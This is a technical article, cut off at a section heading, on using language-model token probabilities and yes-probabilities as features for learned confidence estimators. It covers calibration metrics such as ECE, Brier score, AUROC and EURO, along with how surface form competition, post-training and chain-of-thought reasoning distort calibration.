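# Language-Model Output Probabilities as Features for a Learned Confidence Estimator, and Their Calibration Problems

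## What a confidence estimator predicts and how it is scored

A confidence estimator is a small trained model that predicts the probability that a language model's answer is correct. The language model that produces the answer is called the target model. The estimator does not have to read the question. Its input can be a few numbers that the target model produces while answering, mainly the probabilities of the words it writes. Engineers built such estimators for speech recognisers in the 1990s, and researchers later applied the idea to machine translation, question answering and large language models. The aim is still to sort answers into those to use, those to check and those to discard.

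### From next-token probabilities to a decision

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

This is the next-token distribution. The software running the model picks a token from it, either the likeliest one or a random draw, and appends it to the text. The model then computes a fresh distribution for the next position. The token probability is the probability of the token that ended up in the text, given all the text before it, and its logarithm is the logprob. The probability of a whole answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a question $x$ is the product of its token probabilities:

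$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose a target model names Canberra as the capital of Australia and writes the name in two tokens, "Can" with probability 0.80 and "berra" with probability 0.99. The answer has probability 0.80 × 0.99 = 0.792. Programs usually add logprobs instead (−0.223 − 0.010 = −0.233), because a product of many small factors becomes too small to store accurately. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, note that this probability is the only confidence signal a language model has by construction; any other signal requires a further prompt or interpretation of the wording. But it measures how likely the model is to produce that wording, not how likely the answer is to be true. The product also shrinks as answers get longer, and many token probabilities are close to 1.

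The target model answers the question, and the software records the token probabilities. The software may also ask the target model a follow-up question, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?", and record the probability that it replies "yes". This yes-probability is usually rescaled so that "yes" and "no" sum to one. The software then computes a feature vector, a list of numbers with the same length and order for every answer. For "Canberra", the list might hold the summed logprob (−0.233), the lowest token probability (0.80), the number of tokens (2) and the yes-probability (0.91). The confidence estimator, a small model such as a logistic regression, a set of decision trees or a shallow neural network, turns the list into a single confidence, say 0.88. A person or a program then accepts the answer, sends it for checking, or abstains. This method requires access to token probabilities,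 which most commercial interfaces and seven of the nine models in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) do not expose.

Where to set the bar for acceptance depends on the price of mistakes. Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, derive it from two quantities: $U_{ct}$, the gain from using a right answer instead of discarding it, and $U_{ca}$, the gain from discarding a wrong answer instead of using it. Expected utility is highest if one accepts exactly those answers whose confidence exceeds

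$$\tau = \frac{U_{ca}}{U_{ct} + U_{ca}}$$

If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 0.9, and "Canberra", at 0.88, goes to a checker. If the harm and good are equal, the threshold is 0.5 and the answer passes. The rule works only if about 88 in 100 answers with a confidence of 0.88 are right.

### The correctness label

Training and scoring an estimator both require a correctness label for each answer, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. For some tasks, a program can assign the label by checking the chosen letter in a multiple-choice test, running unit tests on code or checking the final number in a mathematics problem. Free text is harder to label, because "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" are the same answer but an exact match against the reference counts only one of them as correct. Word-overlap scores give partial credit, so they need a cut-off to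 produce a 0 or 1 label. For summaries, Subramani and colleagues set theirs at 0.3 on ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences.

Another language model can also act as judge. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which receives the question, the reference answers and the answer under test, and returns a score from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with 0.5 as the threshold. Its judgments differed from human judgments on fewer than 6% of 100 hand-checked answers.

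Few researchers check their automated judges against human labels. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, reviewed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation and found automated labels in 91% of them. A judging model appeared in 38.8%, exact or fuzzy matching in 20.9% and human labelling in 9%. Only 14 of the 61 papers with automated judges had compared the judge with people. Ilia and Aziz also collected human labels for the answers of four small models to 300 trivia questions and used them to rank seven confidence measures. When a poor judge supplied the labels instead, the measure that ranked first under human labels often dropped to between fourth and sixth place. The informative measures were affected most, as one would expect, because flipped labels do more harm to the measured performance of a score that cleanly separates right answers from wrong ones. *Addressing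 Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) shows that researchers can also improve a favoured method's rank just by choosing a suitable correctness function. For a trained estimator, the labels affect training as well as scoring, because it learns to predict the judge's verdict.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that turn out right at that confidence. Writing $c$ for the confidence and $y$ for the label, a perfectly calibrated estimator satisfies

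$$P(y = 1 \mid c = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

Discrimination is the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones, regardless of the exact confidence values. Ten hypothetical answers, seven of them right, illustrate how the usual scores measure calibration and discrimination.

| Answer | Confidence | Label | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 1 | 0.0004 |
| B | 0.95 | 1 | 0.0025 |
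| C | 0.92 | 0 | 0.8464 |
| D | 0.90 | 1 | 0.0100 |
| E | 0.85 | 1 | 0.0225 |
| F | 0.75 | 1 | 0.0625 |
| G | 0.70 | 1 | 0.0900 |
| H | 0.65 | 0 | 0.4225 |
| I | 0.40 | 1 | 0.3600 |
| J | 0.20 | 0 | 0.0400 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the $N$ answers into $M$ groups $B_m$ of similar confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each group by its size:

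$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

With five groups of width 0.2, answers A to E have mean confidence 0.92 and accuracy 0.80, a gap of 0.12. Answers F to H have mean confidence 0.70 and accuracy 0.67, a gap of 0.03. I and J are each alone in a group, with gaps of 0.60 and 0.20, and the middle group is empty. The weighted sum of the gaps is 0.06 + 0.01 + 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.15. With two groups of width 0.5, the same ten answers give 0.11. *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models* (Geng, Cai and colleagues, 2023) lists this sensitivity to group width among the drawbacks of ECE. It is a reason not to read much into small differences in ECE.

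The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and label:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

The last column of the table sums to 1.857, so the score is 0.186. Log loss punishes confident errors harder:

$$\text{LL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[y_i \ln c_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-c_i)\bigr]$$

It comes to 0.57 here, and nearly half of that comes from answer C, which was wrong at a stated confidence of 0.92. Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probability. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) traces this idea to Winkler and Murphy in 1968. For an answer with a 0.7 chance of being right, the expected squared error of stating $c$ is $(c - 0.7)^2 + 0.21$, which is smallest at $c = 0.7$.

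AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination alone. It is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c^{+} = c^{-})$$

Pairing each of the seven right answers with each of the three wrong ones gives 21 pairs. Two right answers rank above wrong answer C, six above H and all seven above J, so the right answer ranks higher in 15 of the 21 pairs and AUROC is 0.71. Guessing gives 0.5. Halving every confidence in the table would leave AUROC at 0.71 but raise ECE from 0.15 to 0.335.

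An estimator that returns 0.7 for every answer puts all ten in one group with confidence 0.7 and accuracy 0.7, so its ECE is 0. Every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5. Its Brier score is (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²)/10 = 0.21. This constant estimator has a better ECE than the one in the table, although it gives no help in choosing between answers. The estimator in the table rightly does better on Brier score (0.186 against 0.21) and log loss (0.57 against 0.61).

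Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, analyze the same constant estimator in general form and add that calibration depends on the set of questions as well as the estimator. When the constant 0.7 is used on a harder test, where the base rate (the share of answers that are right) is 40%, its ECE rises from 0 to 0.3. Matta and colleagues also measured a score similar to the yes-probability, the rescaled probability of "True" when a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model verified its own answers to 1,500 factual questions. Its AUROC was 0.596, not far from guessing, and a root-mean-square version of its ECE was 0.70. Developers seldom publish such figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports on nine model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

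Subramani and colleagues argue further against ECE by imagining a target model that is right half the time and four estimators for it. The "oracle" returns 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, while the "probabilistic oracle" returns 0.75 and 0.25. The other two ignore the answer. One always returns the base rate of 0.5, and the other returns a random number between 0.25 and 0.75. The ECE values in the first three rows below come from their paper, and the other entries follow by arithmetic.

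| Estimator | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Probabilistic oracle | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 1 |
| Base rate | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Noisy base rate | about 0.125 | 0.271 | 0.5 |

ECE gives the same score to a perfect estimator (the oracle) and an uninformative one (the base-rate estimator). It ranks the probabilistic oracle last, even though that estimator makes flawless decisions at any threshold between 0.25 and 0.75. Subramani and colleagues propose an alternative, EURO, which is the share of the oracle's utility that an estimator achieves at a given threshold. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the oracle scores 1 and the base-rate estimator 0.75. The criticism of ECE does not apply to the Brier score, which already ranks all four estimators correctly. Unlike the Brier score, EURO gives a separate score for each level of risk. At a threshold of 0.9,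 for example, the probabilistic oracle accepts nothing and scores 0.9.

Murphy's 1973 decomposition shows that the Brier score accounts for both calibration and discrimination. The score equals reliability (the squared gaps between confidence and accuracy), minus resolution (how far the accuracy of different confidence groups spreads around the base rate), plus uncertainty, which is $b(1-b)$ for a base rate $b$ and which no estimator can change. For the probabilistic oracle, this gives 0.0625 − 0.25 + 0.25. Its entire penalty is a reliability error, which a simple function that maps 0.75 to 1 and 0.25 to 0 would remove. No function of the constant estimator's output can tell two answers apart, because every answer gets the same value, so discrimination has to come from the features.

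### From speech recognition to language models

This design predates large language models. Weintraub, Beaufays and colleagues (1997), in *Neural-Network Based Measures of Confidence for Word Recognition*, fed 13 features of each word from a speech recogniser into a neural network with two hidden layers of 50 units. Four of the features came from the recogniser's language model, including the word's log-probability. The recogniser got about 51% of the test words right, so always predicting the base rate would give a mean squared error of 0.2499; the network reached 0.1852. The language model's log-probability helped little on its own. When it was the only feature, 46% of words were wrongly accepted or rejected, compared with 49% for the base rate and 28% for all features.

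Gandrabur and Foster (2003), in *Confidence Estimation for Translation Prediction*, used small neural networks to estimate confidence in a tool that suggests the next few words to a translator. For the weakest of their three translation models, AUROC rose from 0.80 with the raw probability to 0.87 with a network. For the two better models, it rose only from about 0.86 to 0.864, and a network without a hidden layer did worse than the raw probability. Dong, Quirk and Lapata (2018), in *Confidence Modeling for Neural Semantic Parsing*, used gradient-boosted decision trees, a sequence of shallow trees in which each corrects the errors left by those before it. Their features included the log-probability of the whole output and its lowest token probability. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, used only seven features: the five highest answer probabilities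 and two text lengths. Their system could then answer 56% of questions at 80% accuracy, compared with 48% using the top probability alone.

Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, applied the method to models that generate their answers token by token. When asked which process has oxygen and sugar as its products, one of their models gave the wrong answer, respiration, a probability of 1.00 and the right answer, photosynthesis, 0.00, both rounded to two decimals. For each question, they multiplied the token probabilities of each candidate answer and rescaled the products to sum to one. They gave this raw confidence to boosted trees of depth four, along with the entropy over the candidates (how evenly the probability is spread), the perplexity of the input (how unexpected its text is to the model) and the lengths of input and output. Jiang and colleagues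 fitted the trees on one group of datasets, tested them on others, and compared them with temperature scaling, which divides all the log-probabilities by one fitted number before rescaling. For UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with three billion parameters, the ECE over all candidate answers was as follows:

| Test questions | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
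| Multiple choice | 0.057 | 0.049 | 0.055 |
| Harder multiple choice | 0.144 | 0.075 | 0.088 |
| Answer taken from a passage | 0.114 | 0.107 | 0.103 |

The trees beat temperature scaling, which fits a single number, only on the passage questions, where their ECE was 0.004 lower. With the 11-billion-parameter version, the trees raised ECE on the ordinary multiple-choice sets from 0.034 to 0.065, while temperature scaling left it almost unchanged at 0.036. The extra features therefore did very little to lower calibration error. Jiang and colleagues reported only accuracy and ECE, so it is unknown whether the features improved the ranking of right answers over wrong ones.

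Subramani and colleagues have since compared methods on both calibration and EURO, using a random forest with richer features. These were mainly the target model's activations, the numbers inside its layers, plus the raw answer probability. On a tool-calling task with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the forest was no better calibrated than Platt scaling or isotonic regression, which only remap the raw probability. Its smoothed ECE was 0.027, against 0.025 for Platt scaling and 0.021 for isotonic regression. But its average EURO was higher, at 0.868 against 0.788 and 0.795 respectively. On summaries of scientific papers, the forest's average EURO was only slightly higher, at 0.785 against 0.781 and 0.778.

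## Why a token's probability is not the chance that the answer is right

The answer probability that Platt scaling and isotonic regression remap belongs to a string of text. For "Canberra" it was 0.79, while the yes-probability was 0.91, and neither number is the chance that the answer is right. For a question $x$, an answer $y$ and a follow-up question $f$, the three quantities are

$$P(y \mid x), \qquad P(\text{yes} \mid x, y, f), \qquad P(\text{correct} \mid x, y)$$

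The target model computes the wording probability and the yes-probability. The chance that the answer is correct also depends on the world, and estimating it requires answers that have been checked for correctness.

A model trained on human text also learns common misconceptions, so it can give a false answer a high probability. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested the June 2023 version of ChatGPT on TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions about such misconceptions. They sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that agreed with the most common answer as the model's confidence in it. This gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.45. Asking the model whether the answer was true gave 0.47. On ordinary trivia questions, the two methods gave 0.14 and 0.16.

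### Many wordings for one meaning

A language model spreads its probability over every possible string, so different ways of writing the same answer take probability from each other. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) gives the example of a multiple-choice question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The right option is "Whirlpool bath", but much of the probability goes to "Bathtub", which is equally valid but not on the list. The paper also reports that GPT-3, when asked for the most populous nation in North America, gave "Canada" a lower probability than "USA" but a higher one than "U.S. of A."

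Suppose the probabilities in the "Canberra" example are as follows.

| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.792 |
| "It's Canberra" | 0.090 |
| "The capital is Canberra" | 0.040 |
| "Sydney" | 0.060 |
| Anything else | 0.018 |

The meaning "Canberra" has probability 0.922, which is 0.13 more than its most likely wording. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) defines surface form competition as this difference, summed over the listed options. The paper also shows that competition cannot change the model's choice if the probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two. With "Canberra" and "Sydney" as the options, 0.148 lies outside and the gap is 0.732, so competition cannot change the choice. The confidence is still 0.13 too low as a measure of the meaning's probability, so competition can worsen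 calibration without affecting accuracy.

Holtzman and colleagues tried to correct for rare wordings by dividing each answer option's probability by its probability after a short generic prompt. With the largest GPT-3, this raised accuracy on the science questions of OpenBookQA from 33.2% to 58.0%. But it lowered accuracy on another science set, ARC-Easy, from 73.5% to 63.3%, so the correction can also remove useful information. Like the original probability, the ratio is not the probability that the answer is correct, and it can exceed 1.

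Some questions also have several right answers with different meanings. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) asked GPT-3 questions such as to name any prime number below 208. The normalised probability of its answer was far too low as a confidence, because the model also gave probability to other correct primes. This probability had a Brier score of 0.374, worse than the 0.341 scored by a constant confidence fitted on other arithmetic questions. On multiplication and division problems with a single right answer, the normalised probability did better than the constant, with a Brier score of 0.104 against 0.153.

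When a question has lettered options, each answer is a single token, so different wordings of the same answer mostly stop competing for probability. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that models of up to 52 billion parameters were well calibrated on many multiple-choice tests in this format. Free-form answers have no lettered options, so Kadavath and colleagues asked the model a two-option question about whether a proposed answer was correct.

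### Asking the target model whether its answer is true

In the P(True) method, the target model first answers the question. A new prompt then repeats the question, presents the answer as a "proposed answer" and offers the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". The confidence is the probability of (A). P(True) is therefore a yes-probability with "True" in place of "yes", and later work usually rescales it in the same way. Different wordings of the same answer can all get the same high score because they no longer compete for probability.

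The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated when it judged human-written options, apart from some overconfidence near 0 and 1. It did worse when judging its own answers. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually near 0.5. Twenty examples made it reasonably well calibrated but did less to improve its ranking of right answers over wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them also helped, mainly on short-answer tasks. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers lie close to its boundary between valid and invalid, or that the model is overconfident about them.

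These were mostly base models, trained only to predict text. More recent instruction-tuned models often do worse. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured an ECE of 0.25 for P(True) with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on trivia questions and 0.44 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The average token probability of the answers had an ECE of 0.17 on the trivia questions and 0.45 on Natural Questions. So asking the model about its answer did not reliably give better calibration than using the answer's own token probabilities.

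A token's probability can differ from the chance that the answer is right because a model can favour "yes" or "no" regardless of the question. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on simple inferences, such as whether someone who will probably be at a party might be there. It measured this bias as accuracy on questions whose right answer was "yes" minus accuracy on those whose right answer was "no", so a model that always replies "yes" scores +1 and one that always replies "no" scores −1.

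| Model | Bias towards "yes" |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +0.84 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | +0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.25 |
| Granite3.2-8B | −0.60 |

Only nine of the 29 models were right more than half the time on both kinds of question. Small changes in wording also affected the answers. When Hasan and colleagues replaced "incorrect" and "invalid" with "not correct" and "not valid", Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of "yes" replies rose from 23.5% to 84.5%.

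Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that five models leaned towards "no" when reading English legal texts. Rewording a neutral two-way choice as a yes/no question raised GPT-4o's negative answers from 1,265 to 2,145 out of 3,394. Braun reads this as a preference for the word "no", regardless of its meaning. Answers to questions like "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" fit that reading less well. In these questions "no" means "valid", and GPT-4o answered "no" 1,476 times, compared with 2,129 choices of the matching option in the neutral version. The models may have been leaning towards rejecting the claim about the text. In either case, developers cannot assume that a new target model is biased towards "yes".

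The yes-probability is still useful as a feature if its bias is constant. Suppose the bias adds 2 to the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, of every "yes". Answers that would have scored 0.30 and 0.80 then score 0.76 and 0.97. Both look reliable, but their order is the same, and a trained estimator can learn to subtract the 2. A bias that varies from question to question does more damage because it can also change the order.

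### How calibration over meanings can arise

Nobody trains a base model to report the chance that its answer is right. Even so, the probability it gives to a *meaning* often matches that chance. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why. They use a function $B$ that maps every wording of an answer to its meaning. The probability of a meaning $k$ is the sum over all its wordings:

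$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z:\,B(z)=k} P(z \mid x)$$

The semantic confidence is the probability of the likeliest meaning. In practice, one estimates it by sampling many answers and counting.

Now suppose that a model has a semantic confidence of 0.7 on a group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. One could improve its predictions by multiplying the probability of every wording of its favoured meaning by $e^{\tau}$ and rescaling. With $\tau = -0.44$, the confidence falls from 0.7 to 0.6. The average log loss on the reference answers then falls by

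$$0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.7} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.3} \approx 0.023$$

per question. Next-token training minimises exactly this loss, so a well-trained model should already have made such an easy improvement. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings if and only if no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss.

The remaining steps of the argument are partly conjecture. The model writes one token at a time, so it can make the adjustment only if it can work out its semantic confidence before it starts to write. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the adjustment is simple to compute if this condition holds, and they assume that training finds simple improvements. The condition is plausible for a question about a capital city, but for a long calculation the model would have to predict its final answer without first working through the steps.

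They tested the theory in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of trivia or factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. They sampled 50 answers to each question. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters. For mathematics problems, they also trained small add-ons to predict the distribution of a model's final answers from the question alone. Calibration was better where the add-on predicted well, as the theory requires.

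This result concerns the probability of a meaning, pooled across its wordings, so it does not imply that the probability of a single wording is calibrated. It also applies only to questions that resemble the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect it to hold on TruthfulQA, where the answer people are most likely to give is often false.

### How tuning and reasoning break it

Most target models have been trained further using ratings of their outputs from people or programs. This changes the goal from minimizing log loss to maximizing expected reward. If one answer is right 60% of the time and another 40%, log loss is lowest when the model assigns them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, but expected reward is highest when it always gives the first. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the base Mistral-7B model and a version fine-tuned on example responses were better calibrated than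 a version that had also gone through direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

Tan and colleagues saw the same pattern in the Olmo2 models, whose developers publish checkpoints from each stage. Every kind of post-training made calibration worse. When Tan's team had the base version of Llama-3.1-8B score the tuned model's answers, the ECE fell from 0.17 to 0.03 on trivia, but only from 0.45 to 0.25 on Natural Questions. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested the same idea on five Qwen3 models, but the base models' scores did poorly compared with self-consistency, the share of repeated answers that agree.

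Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out its working before the answer, causes a different problem. The probability of an answer $a$ is an average over all the chains of reasoning $r$ that the model might write:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r)$$

The software records $P(a \mid x, r)$ for only one chain. Suppose that 60% of a model's chains lead to 42 and 40% lead to 36, and that the final number has probability 0.99 after either kind of chain. The recorded confidence is then always 0.99, even though a second attempt would often give a different answer and, if 42 is right, 40% of the answers are wrong.

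*Multiple Choice Questions* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on more than 15,000 exam questions. Reasoning raised the average probability of the chosen option for every model, and raised it more when the option was wrong. With reasoning, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.11 to 0.28 for Llama-3.1-8B but fell slightly for GPT-4o, from 0.13 to 0.11, because accuracy also improved. On questions where the model chose the same option with and without reasoning, ECE rose for all seven models. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) shows an extreme case in models that read images. When the models reasoned and answered a second time with the earlier text still in context, the probability of the answer rose to nearly 1, with no gain in accuracy.

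Nakkiran and colleagues found the opposite error, underconfidence, when they sampled many chains from base models. On grade-school mathematics, the most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the 50 samples. The two findings are compatible. In the example above, sampling gives 42 a confidence of 0.6, which is too low if such majority answers are nearly always right, while the last token of one chain gives 0.99, which is too high.

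A model's confidence after reasoning still carries information about correctness. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked models to state their confidence in words, and six reasoning models were better calibrated than their non-reasoning counterparts in 33 of 36 settings. In one of Fu and colleagues' examples, the chosen option had a probability of 94% after a coherent but wrong argument, whereas correct arguments usually led to more than 99%.

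### Raw scores on mathematics problems

Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, compared such scores on five open models and three sets of mathematics problems: GSM8K, SVAMP and the harder GSMHard. Four of their scores need no extra computation. They average token probabilities over either the final answer or the whole response, using either the ordinary mean or the geometric mean:

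$$\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right)^{1/T} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_t\right)$$

The geometric mean of the token probabilities is the answer's joint probability, normalised for length. An unlikely token lowers it more than it lowers the ordinary mean. For example, nine tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.05 have an ordinary mean of 0.90 and a geometric mean of 0.73.

Ma and colleagues also tested P(True) and a score based on dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. They kept the response fixed, ran the model several times with dropout, and measured how much the distributions for the answer tokens disagreed. The disagreement for each token is the entropy (spread) of the averaged distribution minus the average entropy of the individual distributions. The confidence is one minus this difference, limited to the range 0 to 1. The table gives the ECE of each raw score on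 GSMHard.

| Target model | Accuracy | Answer, mean | Answer, geometric | Response, mean | Response, geometric | P(True) | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.350 | 0.622 | 0.615 | 0.457 | 0.320 | 0.333 | 0.152 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.258 | 0.725 | 0.722 | 0.636 | 0.597 | 0.251 | 0.078 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.320 | 0.637 | 0.631 | 0.588 | 0.556 | 0.634 | 0.102 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | 0.810 | 0.190 | 0.190 | 0.144 | 0.128 | 0.183 | 0.028 |
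| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.701 | 0.298 | 0.298 | 0.266 | 0.256 | 0.285 | 0.188 |

The mean over the whole response had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than both answer-only scores in all 15 combinations of model and problem set. The geometric mean did so in 13 of the 15.

Dropout has the lowest ECE in every row, but Ma and colleagues chose the dropout rate for each model and problem set on 100 labelled examples, and the result depends heavily on that choice. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, raising the rate from 0.10 to 0.20 increased ECE on those examples from 0.159 to 0.576. P(True) needs no such tuning. Appending its follow-up question to the original response, instead of starting a new prompt, works about as well. It matched or improved ECE in 10 of 15 settings and cut the extra tokens to process by 88%.

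A score can also have a lower ECE because its average happens to be close to the model's accuracy. For Llama-3.1-8B, the geometric mean over the response had an ECE of 0.117 on GSM8K and 0.170 on SVAMP, where the model got about 82% of the problems right, and 0.320 on GSMHard. These values are consistent with an average score of around 0.7 on all three sets, which is too low for the easy problems and far too high for the hard ones. On GSMHard, its Brier score was 0.299, compared with 0.606 for the answer-only mean. Always predicting the base rate of 0.35 would have given 0.228, so neither raw score was usable as a confidence estimate.

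### Saturation and small differences

The answer-only columns show saturated confidence. For Qwen3-8B-Thinking, accuracy and ECE add up to exactly 1, as they would if every answer had a confidence of about 1. Once the model has written out a calculation that ends in 42, it has little to do except copy that number into the answer, so right and wrong answers both get probabilities near 1.

Softmax compresses differences in score when the probability is near 1. If only two tokens compete and one scores 5 higher than the other, its probability is 0.9933. If the gap is 10, its probability is 0.99995. Doubling the gap raises the odds from about 150 to 1 to 22,000 to 1, but it raises the probability by less than 0.007. The log-odds in the two cases are 5 and 10, so converting probabilities to log-odds may recover differences that are hard to see near 1.

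Differences too small to notice at one token can also add up over a response. Ma and colleagues plotted the running average of token probabilities for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K. The curves for right and wrong responses overlapped at first, because many responses open with similar phrases. Later, the average tended to rise in right responses and fall in wrong ones.

A simple calculation shows why length helps. Assume that the average logprob is −0.02 per token in right responses and −0.03 in wrong ones, and that individual tokens vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.2. One token is nearly useless for telling the responses apart. Averaging over $T$ independent tokens shrinks the random variation to $0.2/\sqrt{T}$ and leaves the difference of 0.01 in place. If the averages follow a normal distribution, AUROC is

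$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.01\sqrt{T}}{0.2\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 0.51 for one token, 0.64 for 100 and 0.76 for 400. Neighbouring tokens in real text are not independent, so the actual gain is smaller.

A score can be badly calibrated and still be a useful feature. Suppose 100 answers score 0.9990 and another 100 score 0.9999. If 40% of the lower group and 80% of the higher group are right, ECE is a very poor 0.40, but AUROC is 0.71. Mapping the two scores to 0.4 and 0.8 brings ECE to zero without changing the order of the answers. Ma and colleagues found that such corrections often worked even for their most overconfident scores, given labelled examples from the same problem set. The correction works only if the software keeps enough digits. If it rounds to two decimals, both scores become 1.00 and AUROC drops to 0.5.

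## Turning one answer's token probabilities into features

A logistic regression or a small neural network needs the same number of inputs for every answer, but an answer has one probability per token, so longer answers have more of them. Summary statistics solve this by reducing a list of any length to a few numbers. The result depends on which tokens are included. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that even for multiple-choice questions, the measured confidence depends on which tokens count as the answer and how the calculation handles length.

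### Summary statistics of one answer

Suppose a target model writes a five-token answer with token probabilities 0.99, 0.98, 0.30, 0.97 and 0.99. The table gives the usual statistics for this answer and for the same answer with 20 more tokens, each with probability 0.98.

| Statistic | Five tokens | Twenty-five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of logprobs | −1.27 | −1.68 |
| Product | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Geometric mean | 0.77 | 0.94 |
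| Arithmetic mean | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Median | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Suppose a program uses answers that score above 0.8, sends those between 0.5 and 0.8 to a checker, and discards the rest. It would use the short answer if it scored by the arithmetic mean, send it to the checker if it scored by the geometric mean, and discard it if it scored by the product or the minimum. The best scoring method depends on what the third token is, so the probabilities alone cannot determine it. A probability of 0.30 is a serious warning if the token begins a name or a date, but harmless if the model was only choosing between "is" and "was".

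The 20 extra tokens add no information about the doubtful token, but they lower the product and raise both means. The minimum stays the same here, but over many answers it also tends to fall with length, because a longer answer has more chances to include an unlikely token.

Quantiles describe the values between the minimum and the maximum. A share α of the values lies below the α-quantile, so the 0-quantile is the minimum and the 0.5-quantile is the median. Software usually interpolates between neighbouring values in the sorted list. For the five-token answer, this gives a 0.1-quantile of 0.57 and a 0.4-quantile of 0.976.

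All these statistics use only the probability of the token in the text. Two others also use the alternatives at the same position. The gap is the difference between the two highest probabilities, $p_1 - p_2$, and the entropy measures how widely the probability is spread:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

The gap between the two highest token probabilities and the entropy of the whole distribution can rank positions differently. Suppose the likeliest token has probability 0.30 and its only rivals have 0.28, 0.22 and 0.20. The gap is 0.02 and the entropy is 1.37 nats. If the likeliest token instead has 70 rivals with probability 0.01 each, the gap is 0.29 and the entropy is 3.58 nats. The first position is more uncertain as measured by the gap, but less uncertain as measured by entropy. Both measures describe a single position, so the software still has to average the values over the answer or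 take the worst one.

### Length bias in sums and averages

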